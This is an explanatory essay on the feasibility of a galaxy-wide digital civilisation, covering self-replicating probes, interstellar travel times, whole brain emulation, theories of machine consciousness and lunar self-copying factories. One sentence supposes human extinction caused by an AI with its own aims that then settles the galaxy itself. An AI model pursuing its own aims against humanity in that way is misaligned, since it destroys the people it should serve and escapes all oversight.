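# A galaxy-wide digital civilisation: whether it is possible and what it implies about the present

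## The claim and the steps it depends on

A galaxy-wide civilisation is one with lasting settlements around a large share of the galaxy's stars, whether or not it has a single government. Nobody has seen any sign of one. Some philosophers and researchers argue that humanity, or machines that humans build, could found one. They add that many of its inhabitants might be digital people, meaning minds that run on computers and are as much persons as humans are, whether copied from brains or built from scratch.

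The idea developed over some seventy years. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the abstract how a machine could build a copy of itself. Later writers attached his name to the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using material at its destination. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors, now called a Dyson swarm, and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. The astronomer Michael Hart in 1975 and the physicist Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that a spacefaring alien species would have reached the solar system long ago, and concluded from its absence that no such species exists. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many human lives the reachable stars could support and how many would be lost by delaying settlement. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013),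 in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated the engineering requirements for sending self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach.

The recent form of the claim comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that this century could bring technology for rapid expansion through the galaxy. Spacecraft would mine materials at their destinations, build robots and computers, and set up durable settlements that run on starlight and house people or their "digital descendants". Whoever directs this expansion might fix the character of the settlements, so this century could determine the galaxy's future for "tens of billions of years, or more", longer than the universe's current age of about 13.8 billion years. In the roadmap to his series, Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*,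 he claims only billions of years.

Karnofsky's claim includes a date, but whether a galaxy-wide digital civilisation is possible is a separate question from whether anyone now alive will see it begin. He points out that even if the technology took another 100,000 years, the delay would not fill one pixel on a chart of the galaxy's history.

### Possible, likely and good

Discussions of a galaxy-wide civilisation often conflate three claims: that physics permits one, that one will probably come about, and that it would be a good thing. The second claim requires the first, but they are otherwise independent. For example, someone could think that such a civilisation is possible and likely but would be terrible.

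Calculation can do much to settle what physics permits, but likelihood also depends on what people want, who can stop them, and whether they live long enough to try. Armstrong and Sandberg treat possibility and likelihood separately. For most of their paper they assume that humanity has a burning desire to colonise the universe, while admitting that no real society is likely to concentrate on one goal in this way. They ask why anyone would bother only near the end. They answer that a large civilisation contains many groups, that some will want to settle new stars and others to escape, and that a dominant group might send out probes first to forestall both. This argument about motives is plausible, but no calculation supports it.

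Karnofsky gives a combined probability of more than 50% to the reasons why expansion might never happen, including that space settlement proves impossible, that nobody wants it, that humanity destroys itself, or that aliens intervene. But he rejects the view that they are overwhelmingly likely, and he calls eventual settlement of the galaxy "at least reasonably likely". In the roadmap, he also gives "a good chance" to the more specific story in which this century's technology leads to a settled galaxy. His estimates are consistent only if "a good chance" can mean less than 50%.

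He also declines to call the outcome good, partly because a settled galaxy might prevent other forms of life from ever emerging. Armstrong and Sandberg lean the other way. They write that if humanity is alone, it may have an obligation to protect the value that so large a future could hold.

### Distances, times and energies

The Milky Way contains about 250 billion stars and is roughly 10 billion years old, according to the figures Armstrong and Sandberg use. Its disc is about 100,000 light years across. A light year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away (Paul 2025, *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth*). The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about twenty trillion times the power humanity uses.

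Present spacecraft are slow by comparison. The fastest, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached 692,000 kilometres per hour in December 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Parker Solar Probe Makes History With Closest Pass to the Sun* (2024). It has since matched that speed several times but not beaten it, according to Starlust's *NASA's Parker Solar Probe hits 430,000 mph during latest flyby*. That speed overstates what engineers can do between stars, because Parker gains it by falling towards the Sun and loses it on the way out. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system, travels at less than a tenth of that speed. Proxima Centauri is about 1,530 light-days away, and Voyager 1 took 49 years to get one light-day from Earth, a distance it reached on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (2026).

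| Spacecraft | Share of light speed | Time to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 0.0057% | 74,000 years | 1.8 billion years |
| Parker Solar Probe, at its fastest | 0.064% | 6,600 years | 160 million years |
| Slowest probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan (not built) | 50% | 8.4 years | 200,000 years |

The last column matters most for the claim because it shows that an object moving at Voyager 1's speed could cross the galaxy in less than a fifth of the galaxy's age. Karnofsky divides the distance to the galaxy's outer edge by the speed of an existing spacecraft and gets about 1.4 billion years, which he considers a massive overestimate of how long expansion would take. However, these figures include only coasting time, not the time needed to stop, build and launch again, and they assume the machine still works when it arrives.

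### The chain of steps

The full claim describes a stable digital civilisation that covers the galaxy and lasts for billions of years. It depends on six conditions, and weaker versions need only some of them.

| Step | What has to hold | What happens if it fails | Which version needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds in computers | A computer can run a mind that is a person | The settlers are living bodies, or machines with no one inside | Only a digital civilisation |
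| Self-copying industry | Machines can make more machines, and copies of themselves, from local material | The home system has to ship whole industries to every star | Any expansion on this scale |
| Flight | A working payload can reach another star and stop there | Civilisation stays around the Sun | Any expansion |
| Spread | Settlement continues until it takes in a large share of the stars | A few colonies exist, most of the galaxy stays empty | Any galaxy-wide civilisation |
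| Stability | Values or rulers can stay fixed for billions of years | The galaxy fills with societies that drift away from their founders' plans | Only a stable civilisation |
| Survival | Civilisation outlives the dangers before launch and those that come afterwards | Expansion never starts, or the settlements die out | Any expansion, and above all a lasting one |

Expansion depends less on the first step, digital minds, than one might expect. A probe needs a control system good enough to run a mine and a factory, but that system need not be a digital person, or even a computer. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that a ship carrying several human couples, life support, databases and an onboard factory would count as a self-replicating probe, since its crew could build and populate another. It would also weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and suffer "a whole host of social problems",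 so they prefer small machines. Karnofsky thinks, according to a note, that expansion would be harder but not impossible if human minds could never be copied into computers. Digital minds matter more to how valuable the expansion would be, because a galaxy full of factories in which nobody experiences anything is very different from one full of people.

Karnofsky's essay uses "stable" in two senses. Sometimes it means that settlements persist, which the table lists under survival. At other times it means lock-in, a state in which some feature of a society, such as its values or rulers, stays fixed for a very long time. He suggests that the designers of a virtual world could create lock-in by making the world reset whenever its society changed in some forbidden way, for instance when a religion gained or lost dominance. This mechanism works only on digital people, so it would fail if minds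 cannot run on computers. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a mechanism that does not need digital people, in which a single decision-maker programs probes once and the probes then stand guard indefinitely.

If neither mechanism works, a galaxy-wide civilisation could still arise, and people today could still affect whether it does, but they would have far less influence over what it is like.

The claim depends on civilisation surviving both before and after launch. Before launch, the threat is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Karnofsky makes an exception for extinction caused by an AI with its own aims, because that AI could go on to settle the galaxy itself. After launch, a supernova can ruin a civilisation living around a handful of neighbouring stars but can do little damage to one spread across the galactic disc. War among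 the settlements remains possible at any size.

The table has no row for willingness, though Karnofsky's reasons for doubt include the possibility that people able to expand might not want to, or that their opponents might stop them. Willingness matters mostly at the flight and spread steps, where somebody has to pay for the launches and the settlers have to want to move on.

The claim can be much less likely than any of the six steps it depends on. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold with a probability of 53%. At 80% each, the probability is 26%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real chances. Treating the steps as independent probably makes the result too low, since a society with excellent automation is better placed for several of them at once. Armstrong and Sandberg present their own plan as a conjunction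 of designs but argue that most parts have substitutes, so a step could still succeed if one of its designs failed. However, the list may omit a requirement, which would make the result too high.

### Exploratory engineering

No one has built a self-replicating probe, so no one can test one. The arguments for feasibility rely instead on exploratory engineering, a term from the engineer Eric Drexler. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, describe it as the study of the ultimate limits of devices that no one has built yet. Their first example is the physicist Richard Feynman's observation in 1959 that known physical law would allow writing a whole encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

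Chris Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes the rules of exploratory engineering from Drexler's book *Nanosystems*. An exploratory engineer rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those that scientists know or can describe with accepted physical models. The aim is to find lower bounds on what is achievable. One sound design proves that at least this much is possible, and a better design can only raise the bound. A probe design can therefore show that a job is possible even if a future civilisation would surely do it differently.

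Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is easy to show that a device is compatible with physics, and much harder to show that people could plausibly build it. To judge what people could build, they assume that humans can eventually do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that humans can automate any task they can perform. Living cells copy themselves, so by the first assumption engineers will one day be able to make self-copying machines of some kind. A reader who doubts either assumption has reason to doubt most of what the paper builds on it.

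Some conclusions of this kind withstand enormous errors. Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred self-copying payload weighs 30 grams, which looks optimistic, so they repeat the calculation for one of 500 tons. The heavier payload raises the time for which the launches would need the Sun's captured energy from at most six hours to at most 11,400 years. The mass has grown about seventeen-million-fold, and the result is still brief beside the age of the galaxy. Other inputs are far less forgiving. For the fastest probes and the most distant galaxies, the plan needs about 31 launches for one probe to get through the dust, and that number grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. Ten times as much dust would turn 31 launches into some 700 trillion. The authors name dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest assumptions. (Journeys inside one galaxy are much shorter, although the dust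 there is thicker.)

Exploratory engineering does not yield dates. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research institute that studies AI progress, defends the method with two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke anticipated the communications satellite by about 19 years. The essay concedes that these examples are selected and that a full record, including failed attempts, might look much worse. Its main complaint is that hardly anyone has estimated how hard it would be to develop a self-replicating probe, even for a very large workforce of capable AIs.

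Social predictions are another weak spot. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but objects to his "seat-of-the-pants social reasoning". The same caution applies to any argument about what the owners of probes would choose that is based on what the probes could do.

Phoenix holds that a scientist who can find no specific error in such a design should say "I don't know" instead of declaring it unworkable. That is fair, and it applies equally to the design's supporters, because a plan can pass every check on paper and still fail as a whole machine. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention that there might be undiscovered limits on what people can automate, how fast they can send large objects, and how long a machine can keep working. The record of how long machines last is short. IBTimes UK reported that Voyager 1 stopped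 returning scientific data on 14 November 2026, four days before it was due to reach one light-day from Earth. Voyager 1 is old and cannot build its own spare parts, so its troubles are weak evidence against a probe that could. But no one has yet built such a probe, and it would have to keep working for well over 100,000 years to make the longest journeys within the galaxy at half the speed of light.

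## Minds that run on computers

A galaxy-wide digital civilisation first requires a computer that can run a mind. If engineers can build one, the settlers of other stars could be software. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, published on Cold Takes, introduces the idea with a character from a 1997 video game based on the American footballer Jerry Rice. The character could only run, catch and take tackles. Karnofsky argues that if the designers kept improving the character until it joked with its virtual children and filed its virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would, it would have a mind that works just like Rice's and would be a digital person.

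A digital person could answer email from a virtual office, or control a robot through its cameras and motors. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects the largest effects to come from copying and speed. Digital people could be copied as easily as other software. They could run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than humans, or slowly to save money. One engineer could make hundreds of copies of herself to try different solutions to a problem, and the copies could then retire to a slow, cheap virtual life. A ship could keep its passengers paused throughout a long flight.

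A stored human mind might weigh very little. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that modelling a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported a way to store 215 petabytes in a gram of DNA, so the model would fit into about a hundredth of a gram. Human neurons might need more memory than a mouse's, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too low, the stored mind would weigh only about ten grams.

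The same data could travel by radio or laser. At a gigabit per second, sending one mind would take four to eight months, and the signal would take 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Nobody today can send data at close to that rate over such a distance. A ship would also have to carry a receiver and a computer to the destination first, but later settlers could then be transmitted without a ship.

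Computers still need raw materials, energy and room, which Karnofsky says are plentiful throughout the galaxy. In a footnote, he adds air for cooling to this list. Space has no air, so a computer there has to radiate its heat away. This requires large radiators but does not rule computers out.

### The case against sending people

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make a detailed case against early crewed settlement in *A City on Mars* (2023). Reproduction is among their most serious worries. No human has conceived or given birth in space. Nobody knows whether a pregnancy would go well or a child would grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, and finding out would mean experimenting on children. Radiation is another unknown, because Earth's magnetic field shields astronauts in low orbit from much of it and nobody has spent as long as two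 weeks beyond that shield.

Settlers would also have to grow their food and recycle their air and water in a sealed system. In the best-known test, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, eight people lived sealed in a glass complex for two years from 1991. They went hungry, and oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14% before managers pumped more in. The Weinersmiths recommend doing research for a long time and then sending many settlers, rather than sending a few people soon.

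Their book is about the Moon, Mars and space stations in the coming decades. Most of these problems would be worse on a flight to another star, because no supply ship could follow. But a society with a thousand years for research might still solve them. The objections are therefore strong evidence that crewed expansion would be slow, heavy and expensive, but weaker evidence that it could never happen.

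Machines avoid some of these problems. They need no pregnancy or childhood, and low gravity does not harm them. Radiation can still flip a bit in memory or ruin a transistor, but engineers already counter that with spare circuits and error-correcting codes, and a compact computer needs much less shielding than a town. Machines do not need a sealed ecology to grow food, but they face a similar supply problem, because a settlement of machines has to make its own replacement chips, and chip factories on Earth depend on a huge network of suppliers. The Weinersmiths also fear conflict over territory and doubt that settlement would pay, and those objections apply to machines too.

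### Copying a brain, step by step

The best-studied route to a digital person is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a detailed plan for it, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, in which they ranked possible models by detail, from whole brain regions down to single molecules. Most of the experts they polled at a workshop expected that success would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of simple firing neurons and a model that includes the chemistry inside each cell.

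Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

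Researchers need recordings of the brain's activity while it is alive, both to set up the model and to check it afterwards. After death, they have to preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its tissue in place. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain so well that its synapses, the connections between neurons, were visible under an electron microscope. The prize was for structural preservation, and nobody has shown that the method also keeps every molecular detail that a memory depends on.

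The next step is scanning, in which a machine cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and an electron microscope photographs each one. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would occupy 20 microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the size of the finished model, which would take up petabytes. The largest human sample scanned this way is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Electron microscopes also reveal little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and preserves chemical labels.

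Software then reconstructs the wiring by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. Correction has been the expensive part, which the Wellcome Trust estimated at $7–21 billion for a mouse brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the full cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, and with the newest software, correction costs roughly as much as imaging. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

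Researchers have mapped whole brains only in small animals. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synapses. The largest finished map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, some 0.2% of the brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the female fly's.

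Researchers turn the map into a model by writing equations for the neurons and synapses. In the simplest version, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The wiring diagram does not contain every number in these equations, so researchers fit the missing ones to recordings or guess them. Then they run the model, connect it to a real or virtual body, and compare its activity and behaviour with those of the living animal.

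### How well the models match

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but no one has produced a convincing digital worm. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or follow a chemical trail. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces a real worm's zigzag path.

Progress has been slow partly because wiring diagrams leave out too much about how neurons communicate. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells. The worm's genome encodes over 300 such signalling molecules. An emulation that omitted them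 would model the worm inaccurately, and there is little reason to expect human brains to be simpler.

Work on young zebrafish is more encouraging. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a very simple model from the wiring of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem. It correctly predicted how different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. So wiring carries a good deal of information about function, at least in a circuit with a narrow job.

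In March 2026 the head of a start-up, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's video showed a virtual fly searching for food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, beside a flickering picture of its brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team joined an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations such as taste to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands, and moves the body accordingly.

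Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the body came with controllers that could already make it walk and groom, and the brain model only selected among them. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model contains none of them. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledges that the visual activity shown hardly affects behaviour, that its team chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

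More fly videos followed in September 2026, when programmers connected the male fly's wiring to games such as *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most of the demonstrations he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the Eon episode by calling for agreed definitions and tests. The field needs them because a video of plausible behaviour does not show whether an emulated brain produced it.

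Models of individual human brains are far coarser. *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* (The Brighter Side of News) covers a study that fitted models to the scans of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 regions, so each region represents almost a billion neurons on average. Fitting a model to the individual instead of a group improved its match with the scans by 12% on average. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports on a project that will collect data for five years to train a model of the human brain, and on doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

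Measurement is the main obstacle at this scale. A review led by Ruohan Zhang argues that a model can be only as faithful as the data that constrain it (summarised in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). No instrument can record a whole living human brain neuron by neuron. Even in small animals, the best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply what they learn to scans of larger brains. Nobody yet knows whether a rule learned from fish and flies would work for people.

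*How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute's article on that 2025 survey, puts human brain emulation a few decades away. One of the survey's authors works at the research institute. Karnofsky sees no good way to forecast the neuroscience and thinks digital people could come soon mainly if AI speeds up research. He calls it "wild" to say that no one will ever copy a mind into a computer, because human brains would then have to be so special that nothing digital could do what they do. That seems right about what physics permits, but it does not show that anyone can read enough out of a particular brain to copy the person.

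### How much computing a mind needs

Estimates of the computing power behind a human mind differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the work of the retina with a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

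In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the brain performs by counting the signals its synapses receive. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. If each signal requires 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith also used an upper bound from physics. The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many operations per second.

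| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | Doing the brain's job | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, from counting signals | Doing the brain's job | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, mouse figures scaled up by number of neurons | Running a simple model of every neuron | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | Emulating the brain | 10¹⁸ |
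| Carlsmith, from the brain's energy use | The most the brain could be computing | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical activity | Emulating the brain | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | Emulating the brain | 10⁴³ |

The last figure can exceed the physical ceiling because a simulation may perform far more computation than the system it simulates. A computer that tracked every molecule in a pocket calculator would need vastly more computing power than the calculator to produce the same answers.

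Carlsmith's best guess was 10¹⁵ operations per second. Karnofsky noted in Cold Takes that a computer costing about $10,000 in 2021 could perform 10¹⁴. At that price, a machine matching the best guess would cost about $100,000, and one matching a high-end estimate of 10²² would cost $1 trillion. For the simple neuron models, memory is a tighter constraint than speed. A leading AI chip holds 288 gigabytes, so a human-sized model would need about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and the links between them would slow it down. Large AI data centres already contain more chips than that. Hardware is therefore a smaller obstacle than measuring the brain, unless a faithful emulation must include all of the brain's chemistry.

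### Minds that nobody copied

Engineers can also build capable machines without copying a brain. AI companies already sell systems that converse and write software, trained on text and by trial and error. This route avoids preserving, scanning and reconstructing a brain. It looks much easier than brain copying for producing a system that can run a mine or a probe factory.

Karnofsky thinks digital people may well be quite unlike today's humans by the time they are possible. He thinks most of his argument applies to any digital beings that matter morally and can deal with their surroundings at least as skilfully as people can. He adds that some beings might have only one of these two properties. There could be very able AIs that experience nothing, and digital beings that have experiences but few skills.

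The makers of an artificial mind would have less evidence that it was a person than the makers of a human brain emulation would. An emulation works the way a conscious being's brain does, which is some reason to think it is conscious too. A system trained on human writing has learned how people talk about their feelings, so its claim to have feelings is weak evidence that it has them.

### Whether a computer could have experiences

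Functionalists hold that a state counts as a pain or a thought because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. In 1995, David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for applying this to consciousness. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that receives and sends the same signals. Your behaviour and the rest of your brain carry on as before. The surgeon continues until only chips are left.

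If experience needed real neurons, it would have to disappear at some point as chips replaced the neurons one by one. It might vanish at a single replacement, but it is hard to see why one cell should matter so much. Or it might fade. Halfway through, you would see only a washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that you saw bright red, so you would be wrong about your own experience even though you were reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded the chips would support the same experience as the neurons. He argued only that fading probably does not happen in our world, not that it is a logical contradiction.

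In Cold Takes, Karnofsky adds a last step in which someone removes the connected chips from the head and feeds them signals from a virtual world. He also argues that a digital copy of him would use the same facts and reasoning as he does to conclude that it was conscious. He asks what rational basis he could have for thinking the copy wrong.

In *Digital people*, Long (2022) counters the replacement argument with a point from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that the surgeon's chip could exist. A neuron's activity may involve so much fine chemical detail that no silicon device could replicate it. The worm experiments give this objection some support, since much of the signalling they found runs through released chemicals rather than the wiring. A functionalist can answer that the chip might release the chemicals too, or that a computer could simulate them along with everything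 else. But simulating everything gives up the gradual swap inside a living head, which is what made the argument persuasive.

John Searle rejected the idea that running a program could be enough to produce consciousness. In his view, which he called biological naturalism, brains cause consciousness through their biology, as stomachs cause digestion. He pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason why a simulated brain should feel anything. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like rain or addition in this respect, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

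The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a newer version of biological naturalism. He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, that feelings are closely tied to that task, and that a brain can't be cleanly divided into software and hardware. A program could model metabolism, but the model would have no body to keep alive. Seth presents this as a serious possibility, not a proof. His critics ask which part of staying alive produces experience, and why a machine that had to maintain itself would lack it.

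Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. It holds that a system's degree of consciousness depends on how far its physical parts act on one another as a single whole, a quantity called Φ, and not on the program it runs. An ordinary processor works through many small, loosely connected steps, so its Φ would stay very low even while it ran a perfect emulation of a human brain. Hardware with circuits physically connected like a brain's could have a high Φ. If the theory is right, digital people would need special hardware to be conscious, though the data describing them could still travel by radio.

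In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, by the formula in Tononi's theory, a large, simple arrangement of logic gates that does nothing intelligent would be more conscious than a human. Tononi accepted the result. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory pseudoscience, a charge many others thought unfair. Functionalists also object that if a perfect emulation could describe experiences in every detail without having any, then people's reports of their own experience are weaker evidence than any theory of consciousness assumes, including Tononi's.

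In a survey Karnofsky cites, 56.5% of philosophers said the mind is physical. He expects most philosophers who hold this view to agree that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, but he acknowledges that this is an inference. The 2020 edition of the survey included a more direct question, and about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. That question covers machines of every kind, so the result may understate how many philosophers think a simulated person would be conscious.

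### If the machines feel nothing

Emulations would not need to be conscious to expand across the galaxy. Karnofsky points out that they would still believe themselves conscious, because the people they were copied from do, and that they could seek to spread and to protect what they valued. Their numbers and speed would probably let them decide the galaxy's future, including the lives of any biological humans in it.

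The moral value of a galaxy settled by digital minds could depend almost entirely on whether they have experiences. A single star might power enormous numbers of them. If they have experiences, their happiness or suffering would soon outweigh everything that has happened on Earth, and whoever controls their virtual environments would have great power to harm them. If they have none, the settled galaxy could be almost worthless unless biological people lived there as well. An emulation would report a rich inner life in either case, so asking it would not show whether it had one.

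## Self-copying machines and the capture of a star's energy

Settlers who travel as software still need computers and power when they arrive, and a self-copying factory would have to build these from local material. Von Neumann placed his first sketch of a self-copying machine in a sea of spare parts. The machine followed instructions on a tape, picked up parts one at a time, threw back those it did not need, and assembled the rest into a duplicate of itself. It then gave the duplicate a copy of the tape and switched the duplicate on.

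The tape describes only the machine, and the machine copies the tape directly, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This resolves an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

### How much of itself a factory can make

A machine copying itself on another planet or moon would have no ready-made parts to use. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, describes a factory that would run on sunlight and make its parts from lunar soil. The factory begins as a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots dig up soil, a chemical plant separates it into elements, a workshop turns the elements into parts, and other robots assemble the parts into machines, including more diggers, chemical plants and workshops.

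Closure is the share of its own needs that a self-copying factory can meet. A factory with complete closure can make all its parts, and can power and control the work without help. The share depends on what the surroundings supply. A robot that only had to fit a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could copy itself easily, but this would prove very little because the surroundings would have supplied almost the whole copy.

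Studies before NASA's had found that lunar material could provide 90–96% of the mass of a space factory. The remainder, which engineers call "vitamin parts", includes the parts that are hardest to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. Even a factory with 96% of its mass from the Moon would therefore be less self-sufficient than that figure suggests.

Obtaining the last few per cent of a factory's materials also takes much more processing. NASA's team calculated that a factory built from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product to obtain all its materials. A factory that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms. In either case, 14 kilograms or less would provide 90% of the materials. The factory must also make its own parts, and any machine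 added to make a missing part has parts of its own. If making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part, the list of parts eventually ends and the factory can be complete. Otherwise, the list never ends.

Closure speeds up production by allowing a plant to copy itself. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 100-ton lunar plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant first doubled its capacity every year for 12 years and then switched to making solar cells, it would take less than 14 years in total.

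### A 500-tonne probe and a 30-gram one

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), Freitas applied the idea to a starship. The ship lands about 500 tonnes of equipment on a small moon of a giant planet, including a 443-tonne seed that grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years. The factory then spends another 500 years building a ship of 10.7 million tonnes, most of which is fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. The first copy therefore takes 1,000 years, and later copies take 500 years each. Armstrong and Sandberg summarise the design as a 500-ton replicator that takes 500 years to copy itself, which leaves out the time needed to grow the factory.

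Freitas chose the 500-year deadline and calculated how much machinery would meet it. A seed left to grow for 1,000 years could build three ships every two years.

The mass comes from a budget for 13 kinds of robot, nine of which travel in the seed. Freitas based it on the performance of 1970s mining machines, refineries and factories, and assumed technology would improve about tenfold. Parts of the budget now look much too heavy. It allows 54 tonnes for six copies of the construction plans, each about a terabyte, but a memory card weighing less than a gram can now hold a terabyte. Other parts may be too light, because the design needs fusion reactors that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg call 500 tons a reasonable upper bound because Freitas's assumptions were conservative. But Freitas said he had not produced a blueprint, and a more complete design might be heavier.

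Armstrong and Sandberg give no such budget for their own 30-gram replicator, but compare it with living things. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and the smallest acorn, at one gram, can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. If engineers could store data as densely as DNA does, the plans and control program would weigh only a few grams, leaving about 25 grams for arms, solar panels and equipment to extract materials from an asteroid.

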